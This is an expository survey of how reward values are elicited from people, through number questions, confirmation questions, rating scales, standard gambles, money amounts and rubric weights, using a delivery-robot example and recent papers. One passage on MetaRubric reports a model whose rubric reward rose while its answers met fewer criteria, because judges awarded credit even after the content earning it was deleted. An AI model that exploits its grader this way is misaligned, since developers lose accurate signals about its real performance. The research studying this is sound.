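# Asking People for Reward Values: Supplying a Number or Confirming a Proposed One

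## What reward values are, and the two ways of asking for them

Reward elicitation is the practice of asking a person for the rewards a machine needs to act as that person wishes. A *reward* is a number that measures how good or bad an outcome, or a single step in a task, is in itself. A planning or learning system looks for the behaviour that collects the most reward, so an error in the rewards can make it behave wrongly. Engineers can write rewards down in advance, but most people find it slow and difficult to put an exact figure on everything that might happen. A system can instead ask its user to supply a number or to respond to one it proposes.

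Suppose a robot delivers parcels around a large house. It earns 10 points for a delivery and 0 for doing nothing. It loses points for every minute it is late and every vase it breaks, but it has not been given the amounts. Its owner has definite values in mind, −1 for a minute of lateness and −40 for a broken vase, and the robot has to find them out.

### Features, weights and long-term value

Minutes late and vases broken are *features*, measurable properties of an outcome. Each feature has a *reward weight*, the number that multiplies it when the robot adds up the reward. With n features the sum is

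r = w1·f1 + w2·f2 + ... + wn·fn

where f1 is the amount of the first feature, w1 is its weight, and so on. With the owner's real weights filled in, the robot's version reads

r = 10 × deliveries − 1 × minutes late − 40 × vases broken.

A delivery three minutes late has a total reward of 7, and one twelve minutes late has a total of −2, slightly worse than no delivery. If the robot arrives on time but breaks a vase, the total is −30, and the owner would much rather it had made no delivery.

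The formula greatly reduces the number of questions the designer has to ask. If a delivery can be anywhere from 0 to 30 minutes late and break anywhere from 0 to 5 vases, there are 186 possible outcomes, but the formula needs only two unknown weights to assign rewards to all of them. It assumes that features do not interact (decision theorists call this additive independence) and that every unit of a feature counts the same, so the fifth broken vase lowers the reward as much as the first. It therefore can't represent an owner who barely minds a delivery being five minutes late but is furious when it is twenty minutes late. The designer can add a feature for her, such as minutes late beyond ten, or abandon the weighted sum. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) instead uses a statistical model in which similar situations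 tend to have similar rewards, and which is flexible enough to fit the patterns in people's answers.

Reward is different from *long-term value*, the total reward expected from a situation onward. When a robot waits at the front door with a parcel in its tray, the reward is 0 because it hasn't delivered anything yet, but the long-term value is close to 10 because a delivery will probably follow. When a robot rolls fast towards a shelf of vases, the reward is also 0 because nothing has broken yet, but the long-term value may be −100. Long-term value is the expected sum r1 + γr2 + γ²r3 + ..., where r1, r2 and r3 are the rewards of the coming steps and γ, the discount factor, makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. The robot chooses its actions by long-term value, which it can calculate from the rewards if it has a map of the house and a fair estimate of its own braking distance.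 The owner may not know either of these, but she knows how she feels about broken vases, so a question should ask her for the reward.

### The unit and the zero point

An answer of −40 for a broken vase has meaning only in relation to the other rewards. Here a delivery is worth 10 points, so a broken vase cancels out the reward from four deliveries. The size of a point is arbitrary, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change which option is best. Suppose the robot can take two routes to the study, both quick enough to be on time. The short one takes 5 minutes and has a 5 per cent chance of breaking a vase, so its expected reward is 10 − 0.05 × 40 = 8. The long one takes 8 minutes and carries no risk, so its expected reward is 10. If every weight is multiplied by 7, the totals become 56 and 70, and the long route still has the higher expected reward.

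Whitfill and Slocum (2025) used this freedom in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. They asked five people to compare pairs of chatbot answers and state how much money they would pay to get one answer instead of the other. They then divided each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the amounts spread. This changes nothing for one person alone, but across five people it assumes that they all care about chatbot answers roughly equally, which the amounts cannot confirm.

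Adding a constant to the reward for each minute, however, can change what the robot prefers. If it loses 1 point for every minute it spends on the job, the short route is worth 8 − 5 = 3 and the long one 10 − 8 = 2, so the robot takes the short route and risks the vases. If it gains 1 point per minute instead, the long route is worth 18 and the short one 13, but standing in the hall with the parcel for an hour, which used to be worth 0, is worth 60.

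The same thing happens generally in tasks that can end, as De Asis, Elsayed and He (2026) explain in *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems*. Subtracting a large enough amount from the reward for every step makes it best to finish as fast as possible, and adding a large enough amount makes it best never to finish. The shift can change which option is best because its total effect depends on how many steps remain, and some actions leave more steps than others. In a task that goes on for ever, subtracting c from every step lowers the long-term value of every situation by the same amount, c + γc + γ²c + ..., which sums to c/(1 − γ) for γ below 1, so the ranking of the robot's options doesn't change. De Asis and colleagues restore the ranking in tasks that end by applying the shift after the finish as well. They treat a finished task as an endless loop of steps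 worth 0 each and subtract c from those steps too, in one lump at the finish.

A question about the reward of a step therefore needs a stated zero, such as "the same as doing nothing". Rating scales often lack one. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) imagine an app that asks the owner of a household robot to rate its behaviour from 1 to 5, in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, a catalogue of the ways people can give feedback to learning systems. These ratings can distinguish good behaviour from bad, but the lowest is still a positive number, so a robot that added up its ratings minute by minute could increase its total by taking longer, even if its owner gave it only ones. Whitfill and Slocum also object to the unit of such scales, since a 5 is not meaningfully five times as good as a 1.

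### Why ask outright

A robot can learn a good deal about its owner's weights without asking for any number. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) survey the sources of this information, including demonstrations of the task, physical corrections, presses of the off switch, and comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two courses of action. They interpret all of these as choices in which the person took the option that was best, or nearly best, by her own rewards.

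The weak point is the list of options. Suppose the owner carries a parcel herself and takes the long way round, arriving six minutes late. A short cut would have got her there on time, but with a 20 per cent chance of knocking over a vase. If she considered the short cut and rejected it, that chance is at least as bad to her as a six-minute delay, so knocking over the vase is at least as bad as a thirty-minute delay. If she had forgotten the short cut existed, her choice of route is no evidence of how much she minds knocking over the vase. The robot sees the same walk in both cases. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge this risk wherever a system has to assume what the options were.

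Comparisons avoid this problem because the system shows the person both options, but they don't show how much better the preferred option is. Whitfill and Slocum prove that if a training method for language models learns only which of two answers to the same prompt people prefer, it cannot always find the model they would like best. In their example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while another has slightly better wording on two other prompts. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, although the correction is worth 100 and each improvement in wording is worth 0.2. They doubt that counting how many people prefer each answer would help, since nearly everyone will prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, just as nearly everyone will prefer one without dangerous advice.

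The theorem only covers comparisons within one prompt at a time. The delivery robot can put two features into one comparison by asking its owner to choose between a parcel that is 30 minutes late and a punctual parcel with a broken vase. She chooses the late parcel (−20 against −30). If the parcel is 50 minutes late, she chooses the broken vase (−30 against −40). Her answer changes at 40 minutes, so the ratio of the two weights is 40. Comparisons can therefore be used to find the weights if someone designs them to trade one feature against another and the owner answers enough of them. Asking her directly gets a figure at once, if she can give one.

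Naming an amount may take little extra effort. Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 money judgments, and the people who made them reported that naming an amount added roughly 6 to 10 per cent to the time per item. A model trained on the amounts predicted further amounts with 56 per cent less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. This is good evidence that the amounts carry information beyond the choices, but weaker evidence that they match what people would really give up, because the models were tested against stated amounts and no money changed hands.

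Asking also lets the system choose what to learn. Lindner and colleagues study a system that learns about rewards only by questioning an expert, who may give a numerical rating to a single situation or a whole run of behaviour, or compare two of them. In their opening example, a robot has four moves in which to collect food for a person whose tastes it does not know. Only two routes could be best. Both pick up the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so rating those foods would not help the robot choose between the routes, and it asks only about the apple and the corn. By the same reasoning, a delivery robot whose routes all avoid the vases does not need to know their value.

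### One number question, three confirmation questions

A *number question*, which some papers call a reward query, asks the person to supply the reward. The robot can ask about a single feature, such as how many points a broken vase is worth, and the owner's answer of −40 is the weight itself. It can also ask about a whole outcome, such as a delivery three minutes late with one vase broken. Her answer of −33 then gives one equation in two unknowns, 10 + 3·w(late) + w(vase) = −33, so the robot has to ask about a second outcome to find both weights.

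A *confirmation question* puts a number forward and asks the person to respond to it. It comes in three forms. Suppose the robot knows only that a broken vase is worth somewhere between −100 and 0, and that it proposes −50. An owner who holds −40 and answers accurately would respond like this:

| Form | Wording | Her answer | What the robot can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number question | How many points is a broken vase worth? | −40 | The weight is −40 |
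| Threshold question | Is a broken vase worth at least −50? | Yes | The weight is between −50 and 0 |
| Match question | Is a broken vase worth about −50, give or take 5? | No | The weight is below −55 or above −45 |
| Accept-or-edit question | A broken vase now counts as −50. Leave it or change it? | Changes it to −40 | The weight is −40 |

Either answer to a *threshold question*, often called a bound query, rules out every value on one side of the proposed number. The wording needs care when the numbers are negative. Because −40 is a smaller loss than −50, it counts as "at least −50", so it is clearer for a robot to ask whether the penalty for a broken vase is 50 points or less.

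The robot learns more from a yes to a *match question* than from a no. A yes would have narrowed the weight to a band ten points wide, while the no rules out only that band and doesn't show whether the true weight is above or below it. Someone also has to decide how close counts as "about". If the robot leaves that to the owner, it can't tell how wide a band she had in mind.

An *accept-or-edit question* can yield exactly what a number question yields if the person edits the proposed value. If she leaves a proposed −50 unchanged, the figure may be right, it may be close enough that she did not bother to change it, or she may not have looked at it.

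A log entry reading "owner confirmed −50" could therefore mean that the owner judged the weight to be no worse than −50, that she judged it to be within 5 points of −50, or that she saw −50 and did not change it. If she believes the weight is −40, her confirmation is accurate in the first sense and mistaken in the second. In the third, she may have been careless or may have reasonably decided to let a small error pass.

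The usual classifications of feedback do not separate these cases well. Metz and colleagues distinguish absolute feedback, which assigns a value to one thing, from relative feedback, which ranks two or more things. The answer to a number question is absolute feedback. The answer to a threshold question has features of both kinds, because it concerns only one thing but compares that thing's value with a given number.

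### Where the questions come from

Both ways of asking are older than reward learning. Decision analysts help people make hard choices by assigning numbers, called utilities, to how much they want each outcome. They measure utilities with a method called the standard gamble. The analyst gives the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. For any outcome in between, the analyst looks for the probability p at which the person has no preference between getting that outcome for certain and taking a gamble with probability p of the best outcome and 1 − p of the worst. The outcome's utility is then p.

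Suppose the best outcome for the robot's owner is a punctual delivery, worth 10, and the worst is a broken vase with no delivery, worth −40. Doing nothing, worth 0, then has a utility of 0.8, because a gamble with a 0.8 chance of the best outcome and a 0.2 chance of the worst has the same expected value: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 0. The analyst can ask her to name p, the chance of the best outcome that makes the gamble as good as doing nothing, or can offer her the gamble with a 0.7 chance and see whether she takes it, which she should refuse to do. Wang and Boutilier used gambles like this, choosing them one after another to reach a sound decision with as few questions as possible.

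Researchers in automated planning took up the problem in the 2000s. Their standard model, the Markov decision process, consists of a set of situations, the actions available in each, the probabilities of what follows, and the rewards. In *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration* (2007), Delage and Mannor treated the entries of such a model as uncertain and looked for the best way to spend money, time or computation on reducing the uncertainty, including by asking for rewards directly. In 2009, Kevin Regan and Craig Boutilier instead asked yes-or-no threshold questions, which they chose for how much the answers would reduce *regret*, the reward lost by acting on an imperfect estimate of the reward function. Their *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes* (2011) covered rewards that add up over separate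 attributes, like the delivery robot's.

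## Asking a person to supply the number

To state a reward, a person needs a scale to state it on. The owner of the delivery robot can place an outcome between two described extremes, name a sum of money, name a probability, or give the reward weights themselves. Suppose a parcel arrives twelve minutes late, which is worth −2 to her, and suppose she values one point at 50 cents. If she answered perfectly, her replies would look like this:

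| Scale | What the robot asks | Her answer | What gives the number its meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | If a broken vase and no delivery is 0, and a punctual delivery is 100, where does this delivery fall? | 76 | The two outcomes at the ends |
| Money | What is the most you would pay to have had this parcel on time? | $6 | Whatever else she could do with $6 |
| Standard gamble | What chance of a punctual delivery, with a broken vase and no delivery otherwise, would be exactly as good as this? | 0.76 | The same two outcomes, and the risk |
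| Weights | If a delivery earns 10 points, how many should each minute of lateness cost? | 1 | The 10 points for a delivery |

All four answers convert to the same reward, −2. The rating and the probability both give −40 + 0.76 × 50 = −2. At 50 cents a point, $6 corresponds to 12 points, and 10 − 12 = −2. The weight gives 10 − 12 × 1 = −2. A real owner's answers would rarely agree this closely, since she might mind lateness a lot and still hate gambling.

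### One state, a whole run or a difference

Whatever the scale, the designer also has to decide what the number is about. Lindner and colleagues cover the main possibilities with a single formula, for what they call a linear reward query:

y = c1·r(s1) + c2·r(s2) + ... + cN·r(sN) + ε

Here s1 to sN are the situations the question is about, r(s1) is the reward of the first, and y is the person's answer. The system chooses the multipliers c1 to cN. The last term, ε, is a random error that follows a bell curve centred on zero.

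Suppose three things happen in one run: a vase breaks (−40), the robot loses three minutes (−3) and it hands over the parcel (10). To ask about a single state, such as the vase breaking, the system includes only that situation, with a multiplier of 1, and the accurate answer is −40. To ask about the whole run, it gives all three a multiplier of 1, and the answer is −33. To ask for the difference between two runs, it puts 1 on everything in this run and −1 on everything in the other. If the other run is punctual, causes no damage and is worth 10, the answer is −43.

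A total of −33 doesn't show how much came from the vase and how much from the lateness, so the robot still has to ask about more than one run. The total also differs from long-term value because it adds up only what happened, so the owner doesn't have to forecast anything.

A difference has the advantage that the zero point cancels. If the owner feels generous and adds 20 to every total, the first run's total rises to −13 and the second's to 30, but the difference is still −43.

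All of these answers are weighted sums of rewards, so Lindner and colleagues can feed them into one statistical model and update it exactly. In one test, a simulated swimming robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal, and it learned from 20 numerical ratings of short clips. Its regret was 2.4 when their method picked the clips and 11.8 when the clips were chosen at random. A program computed every rating from a hidden reward function, so the test does not show whether people find it easier to judge a state, a run or a difference.

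### Rating between described end points

The owner watches a run, or reads a description of one, and marks a point on a line whose two ends stand for outcomes she knows. To turn her mark into a reward, the robot needs the rewards of the two ends:

reward = low end + (mark ÷ 100) × (high end − low end)

The ends of the scale determine how finely the owner can answer. If the scale runs from −40 to 10 and is divided into steps numbered 1 to 100, one step is half a point, or thirty seconds of lateness. With only ten steps, each step is five points, or five minutes. If the designer lowers the bottom end to −5,000 to include a house fire, a punctual parcel with a broken vase belongs at 99.2 on the 1 to 100 scale. A perfect delivery is at 100, so the owner may well give both of them 99 or 100.

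Seeing examples from different points on the scale can help a person score consistently. In *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked people to score whole runs of a simulated robot arm from 0 to 10 as it learned to press a button. Beside each new run, the screen showed four runs the user had already scored: the two closest to it in predicted total reward and the two with the most similar arm movements. Users could skip a run or change an earlier score.

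About three hundred scores were enough to train the arm well. However, the human test was tiny (the paper gives the number of users as two in one place and four in another), and in the main experiments a program produced the scores by mapping the true total reward linearly onto the scale. The training method uses the scores to work out which of two runs is better and how sure to be about it. An 8 against a 4 therefore counts as a firmer preference than an 8 against a 7, but the 8 need not be twice as good as the 4.

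Another approach is to describe ranges of the scale in words. For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) recruited 182 lawyers and finance professionals to rate the importance of criteria for grading chatbot answers. For each criterion, the professional first picked one of six described levels and then a whole number within it. A criterion is worth 8 to 10 if an answer would fail without it, 4 to 7 if it makes an acceptable answer materially better, and 1 to 3 if it is a nice extra. The negative levels mirror these, down to −10 for errors that make an answer invalid, harmful or unethical. Akyürek and colleagues say that picking the level first makes the numbers less noisy and more consistent. The descriptions put criteria in a sensible order, but they don't establish that one essential point at 10 is worth five nice extras at 2, which is how the scoring treats them.

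### The standard gamble

The standard gamble compares an outcome, here the parcel coming twelve minutes late, with a gamble between a punctual delivery and a broken vase with no delivery. The analyst asks the owner for the probability p at which the two are equally good to her.

She can find it by trying values. At p = 0.9 the gamble is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5 to her, better than −2, so she would take it. At p = 0.6 it is worth 6 − 16 = −10, so she would rather have the late parcel. At p = 0.76 it is worth −2, the same as the late parcel.

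The method works only if her preferences obey certain rules, which Whitfill and Slocum list because their proofs depend on them. She must be able to compare any two prospects, and her preferences must not be circular. Continuity requires that if she prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B. An owner who would not accept any chance of a house fire to get a parcel on time breaks this rule, and no p below 1 will satisfy her. Independence requires that if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a 30 per cent chance of A to a 30 per cent chance of B when the other 70 per cent is the same.

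When the rules hold, a robot can use the probabilities as rewards, multiplying them by chances and adding up the results, as it does when it weighs a 5 per cent risk of breaking a vase. A rating of 76 is not guaranteed to work this way. Suppose a cautious owner rates the late parcel at 76 but would refuse the gamble unless the chance of a punctual delivery were at least 0.9. Her p of 0.9 gives the late parcel a reward of −40 + 0.9 × 50 = 5, instead of the −2 that her rating gives. A robot that plans with the 5 will deliver late more often to keep the vases safe, as she would want.

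An outcome beyond the extremes has to go into the gamble, with the nearer extreme offered for certain. Suppose the robot breaks two vases and delivers nothing, which is worth −80 to the owner. The analyst offers her a choice between one broken vase for certain and a gamble between a punctual delivery and two broken vases. She is indifferent when 10p − 80(1 − p) = −40, which gives p = 0.44. The inferred reward is quite sensitive to her answer. If she rounds p to 0.5, the reward for two vases comes out at −90 instead of −80. With the original extremes, p is 0.98 for a parcel one minute late and 0.96 for a parcel two minutes late, so she has to tell these two chances apart to give a useful value for a minute's delay.

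### A sum of money

Willingness to pay measures how much better one outcome is than another. The robot describes two outcomes, such as the parcel arriving with the vase broken or with it intact, and asks the owner for the most she would pay to get the better one. If she says $20 for the vase and 50 cents for each minute saved, the vase gets 40 times the weight of a minute. The worse outcome is the zero of the scale, and the dollar is the unit. The conversion works only if a dollar is worth the same to her however many she has already spent. Economists call this assumption quasi-linearity, and it is reasonable for a vase but much less so for a house.

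Whitfill and Slocum chose money because they wanted one unit that would apply to every prompt a chatbot might receive. Their proof shows why choices alone don't supply one. Suppose two models differ on only two prompts, and each model gives the better answer to one of them. Two developers agree about which answers are better but disagree about which prompt matters more, so they prefer different models. Because their choices between answers are identical, a training method that uses only those choices must give them both the same model, and one of them gets the model they like less. Collecting more choices of the same kind doesn't help, since the developers would agree on those too.

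Their second theorem states how much freedom a set of rewards has. Two reward functions r and r′ rank all models identically exactly when

r′(x, y) = a·r(x, y) + b(x)

where x is the prompt, y is the answer, a is a positive number common to all prompts, and b(x) can be different for each prompt. A question therefore needs no shared zero from one prompt to the next, but it does need a shared unit. An amount of money for moving from one answer to another supplies the unit, and b(x) cancels in the subtraction. Given enough accurate amounts to cover every prompt and answer, training on them always finds the model the developer prefers.

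The trade-offs also occur in practice. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out comparisons while they trained a model by direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that adjusts a language model to favour the answers people chose. The model improved overall but ended up worse on 27 per cent of the comparisons. Training sacrificed performance on some prompts without information about how much each one mattered. A developer could in principle ask people to compare whole models, but Whitfill and Slocum think a labeller might need weeks to decide between two chatbots.

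Their labellers saw a prompt and two answers, put the better one on top and typed an amount of money. The instructions defined this amount as the most they would be happy to spend to get the better answer. An illustration in the paper describes the amounts as coming out of one fixed budget for all prompts, so spending more on one improvement would leave less for the others. But the instructions don't mention a budget, and the conclusion lists a fixed budget as something to try in future. For some of the data, labellers counted a reference improvement as 1 and stated the others in proportion to it, instead of using money.

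The amounts look sensible in the examples. One labeller gave 6.34 for replacing a spreadsheet error message with a proper answer to a question about data structures. Another item got 0.13 because both explanations of "nuclear family" were accurate and one was a little more informative. The five labellers were undergraduates and freelancers who earned about $15 an hour, plus bonuses for agreeing with one another. Each training item had one labeller, and on a small separate set the labellers agreed about 67 per cent of the time. The theorems are about one developer's preferences, but the data pool five people's judgements.

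Three training experiments compare DPO with a version that fits the amounts. The first used two models that differed on only three prompts, so that labellers could say which model they preferred overall. Training then set the weight given to each model. Over 401 trials, training on amounts favoured the labeller's preferred model 90 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for training on choices. In the 48 trials where the two methods disagreed, the amounts gave an acceptable result in 44 and the choices in 16 (both could be acceptable if the labeller had no preference). This is the most direct evidence in the paper because the people who supplied the amounts also said which model they wanted, although choosing a mixture of two models is far simpler than training one.

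The second experiment used an existing reward model instead of human respondents to supply both the preferences and their exact sizes. A 7-billion-parameter language model trained on the sizes earned 50 per cent more reward than one trained on the choices. After 2,000 training steps, it was already earning more reward than the other did after more than 14,000. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that sizes would be worth collecting even if they could get only a tenth as many of them as choices, which is slightly more than the roughly sevenfold difference in training steps supports. The simulated labels also contained no mistakes, so the gain is closer to an upper limit than to a prediction of what human labels would achieve.

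The third experiment used the real amounts in full training:

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the answer people preferred | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by the stated amounts | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as a language model judged it | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Only pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Only pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
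| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard test | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Both models agree with people about half the time, but the model trained on amounts does better on the pairs that matter more and worse on style, as the theory predicts. The differences are small and reported without error margins, and their size depends heavily on a setting that limits how much training can change the model. The weighted score was 76 per cent for amounts and 47 per cent for choices with a looser limit, but 28 and 23 per cent with a tighter one. The two models scored almost the same on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

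The experiments used few labellers and no payments, so they don't show how well the method would work for a company with thousands of raters. In an ideal version, the researchers would sometimes take the stated sum from the labeller and provide the better good in return, so that exaggerating would cost the labeller money. Whitfill and Slocum found this hard to arrange for chatbot answers.

### Stating the weights

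The owner can also give weights for features instead of values for outcomes. Her robot lists the features, sets the scale by making a delivery worth 10 points, and asks how many points to subtract for each minute of lateness and each broken vase. She has to think of every feature that might matter, including those that have never caused trouble.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the difficulty with a woman, Alice, who is setting up a program to buy flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She starts with a weight of −1 per dollar, and the program picks a $6 flight with a stopover. She adds a weight of −5 for stopovers, the program picks a $7 nonstop flight, and she considers the job done. Her trials never showed her that overnight flights needed a penalty too, so she didn't add one. The next time the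 program runs, it books a cheap overnight flight.

Alice's weights show that she likes the $7 flight, but not how she would rank the flights the program didn't choose. Mindermann and colleagues therefore replace the single large design task with a series of small questions. In one kind of question, the person picks the best of a few complete sets of weights. The program might offer Alice two sets that both ignore stopovers. One leads it to choose a daytime flight at $8, and the other an overnight flight at $6. If she picks the first, the program learns that she would pay $2 more to avoid flying overnight.

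The other kind, which Mindermann and colleagues call a feature query, is a number question. The system leaves one, two or three weights for the person to set and fixes the rest. They imagine sliders that change the behaviour on the screen as she moves them. Fixing the other weights gives her a definite behaviour to look at, so she doesn't have to state a trade-off in the abstract and worry about odd cases where her number might go wrong.

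Her answer then depends on the weights the system has fixed. Suppose the delivery robot fixes the weight for a broken vase at −80, twice the owner's true weight, and lets her set the weight for lateness while she watches which route it takes. If every route delivers the parcel, she gets the behaviour she wants by setting lateness to −2, also twice her true weight. Recording −2 as her true weight would be wrong, so the method treats her setting as a sign of which behaviour she likes, given the fixed weights, and infers her true rewards from that.

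Mindermann and colleagues explain why small sets should be easier to judge. If two sets of weights differ on many features, some differences favor one set and some the other, so it is hard to say which is better overall. When only a few weights vary, the person can look at what each one does. Small questions can also reveal more in the long run. Picking the best of five sets once has five possible answers, while comparing them two at a time can reveal a complete ranking, one of 120 possible rankings.

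Experiments with simulated respondents support the second advantage. In a flight-buying task and a navigation task, each with 20 features, Mindermann and colleagues asked up to 20 questions and then measured regret in new environments. Larger sets did better on the first question, but as few as five questions with small sets outperformed a single choice from a big set. Feature queries worked well even with one free weight. The paper hypothesizes that real people judge small sets more accurately but leaves testing this to later user studies, and the simulation did not make respondents less accurate as the sets grew. The method cannot learn the weight of a feature that never appears in the environments it shows.

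### Points for grading criteria

The largest current use of stated weights is grading language models' answers. Experts list criteria for a good answer and assign points to each. A criterion is a feature that is either present or absent, and its points are its reward weight. Another language model checks the answer against each criterion, and a program adds up the points for the criteria met.

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, is the best-known example. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that the company built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, and that it contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains that physicians wrote the criteria and that each is worth from −10 to 10 points, excluding 0. An answer's score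 is the sum of the points for every criterion it meets, divided by the total positive points available.

Suppose a patient describes chest pain, and the list gives 10 points for urging emergency care, 6 for asking when the pain began and −8 for stating a wrong dose of aspirin. An answer that urges emergency care but gets the dose wrong scores (10 − 8) ÷ 16 = 0.125. HealthBench has become a standard test, and Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) note in *HealthBench-Psych* that several large companies now include it in their published reports on new models. The formula can also serve directly as a reward. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025), a model trains on HealthBench conversations and receives this score as the reward for each answer, after judging for itself which criteria the answer meets.

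Because HealthBench divides by the points on offer, missing a 10-point criterion takes away half the available score when a conversation's positive criteria add up to 20, but a tenth when they add up to 100. HealthBench then gives every conversation equal weight in the average, whether it concerns a heart attack or dry skin. The points settle trade-offs within a conversation, but training on the average gives a model no expert judgement about which conversations matter most. Whitfill and Slocum identified the same gap in plain choices.

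Later projects differ in how they get experts to agree on the points. Most of them built tests rather than training rewards, but the procedures would be the same for either purpose. For *LexRubric* (2026), Chen, Li and colleagues had legal experts first agree on standards for recurring matters, such as urgent deadlines or missing facts, and then score each criterion from −10 to 10. Several experts independently wrote criteria for each question, and reviewers merged the lists. The work, including reference answers, cost about $154,000 for 872 questions, or about $177 each. In OpenAI's successor to HealthBench, at least three physicians reviewed every example over three phases, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026).

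The scales vary widely. *LifeSearch* (2026) has annotators give each criterion a weight between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.1. *Xpertbench* (2026) uses a language model to draft the criteria, which experts then revise and weight from 1 to 10. It doesn't limit how often an expert can use the same weight, so an expert could give every criterion a 9. *FinEvo-Bench* (2026) prevents this with a fixed total. One finance expert divides 100 points among the criteria, so raising one weight means lowering another, and a second expert tests the result on six tasks.

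A long list of criteria can also distort the total, because ten small checks on file layout may outweigh one check on the final answer. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of financial spreadsheets, deals with this by having experts set weights at two levels. They rate the importance of each criterion on a four-level scale and separately decide each category's share of the score. Documentation and formulas have ten criteria each, but documentation gets 4 per cent of the score and formulas get 12 per cent. Among the criteria that apply to every task, the correct final calculation counts about 130 times as much as the correct file extension.

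Few of these procedures check whether the point total matches the experts' judgement of a whole answer. Independent experts who reviewed Akyürek and colleagues' finished criteria endorsed 93.9 per cent of them, but agreeing that a criterion is valid is easier than agreeing that it deserves a 7. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) describes a stricter check. Experts grade a fixed set of examples, and the system derives a few weighted criteria from their grading. It uses the weighted sum as a reward only if the sum ranks examples in the experts' preferred order.

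Expert time is expensive, so developers are also trying to use less of it. In *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), a language model compares the criteria two at a time and derives weights from the results. These weights predict people's preferences better than equal weights do, but the paper warns that the model may not know enough to judge what is important in a field such as healthcare. In *ClinAlign* (2026), physicians edit lists of criteria that a model has drafted. Models trained on the edited lists did better than models trained on the drafts, but the edits changed the wording of the criteria too, so the gain can't be attributed to better weights.

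Good criteria are of limited use if the model that applies them does so inaccurately. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, trained a model on HealthBench. Its reward rose, while a panel of stronger models found that its answers met fewer of the criteria. To see why, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and deleted the content that earned it. One judge still gave the credit 82 per cent of the time, and a newer one 70 per cent.

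Their remedy makes the judge look for evidence before it awards credit, and it changes the weights during training. Groups of criteria that the model misses more often than average gain weight and the others lose it, within limits that keep optional criteria from outweighing essential ones. The adjusted weights then reflect the model's current weaknesses as well as the importance each criterion had in the original list, so a developer who wants to know what the experts valued has to keep that list.

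## Errors people make when they supply the number

A broken vase is worth −40 to the delivery robot's owner, but she may say −30 when the robot asks on Monday and −70 when it asks on Friday. Her husband may mean something else by the same number. She may also give points to a step because something good usually follows it, or because she wants to encourage the robot. Asking her again and averaging the answers reduces random scatter, but it doesn't correct an error she makes the same way every time.

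### The same person on different days

Suppose the robot can arrive on time with a 5 per cent risk of breaking a vase, or three minutes late with no risk. It loses 3 points for the delay, while the risk lowers its expected score by 5 per cent of the penalty for a vase, so the risky route is better if the penalty is below 60. The robot would therefore take the risky route with the owner's Monday answer and the slow one with her Friday answer. If she had said −30 and −50, it would have taken the risky route both times.

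Film recommenders learn from the star ratings people give, but people don't always rate the same film the same way. Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver (2009), in *I Like It... I Like It Not*, had people rate the same films more than once. The root-mean-square gap between two ratings of a film by the same person, a measure that gives large gaps extra weight, was between 0.56 and 0.82 stars on a five-star scale. If the errors in each rating are independent, the error in a single rating is smaller by a factor of √2, or roughly 0.4 to 0.6 stars.

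Repeat ratings of language models' outputs can look steadier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. They rated some pairs again after a long delay, with the responses in the opposite order, and no second rating differed from the first by more than one point. This is somewhat reassuring, but one point is a quarter of the scale's range.

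The annotators in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) were less consistent. They scored texts for subjectivity, and two of them later rescored 250 texts. Their second scores correlated with their own first scores at 0.58 and 0.42. The 250 texts included some on which the first scores had been more than 50 points apart, so an ordinary sample might have shown higher correlations. The two annotators' second scores correlated more strongly with each other, at 0.68. Independent random errors would be unlikely to produce this pattern. It seems more likely that both annotators had changed their idea of what the scale measured, in which case averaging the two rounds would mix answers to two different questions.

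Some of the inconsistency would remain if people chose labels instead of supplying numbers. In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026), experts tagged the errors in AI-written descriptions of video clips, then tagged 30 of the clips again. Their agreement with their own earlier tags, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect, 0 is what chance would give), was 0.66 for English-sounding phrasing in Italian descriptions but only 0.19 for missing names.

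In *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) had one group of crowdworkers rate a robot's behaviour with numbers and another group judge it good or bad. The numbers were less consistent when the same person labelled the same behaviour twice, because a ten-point scale offers more ways to be off by one. The difference disappeared once small mismatches counted as agreement. The numbers helped the robot learn if the program rescaled them first.

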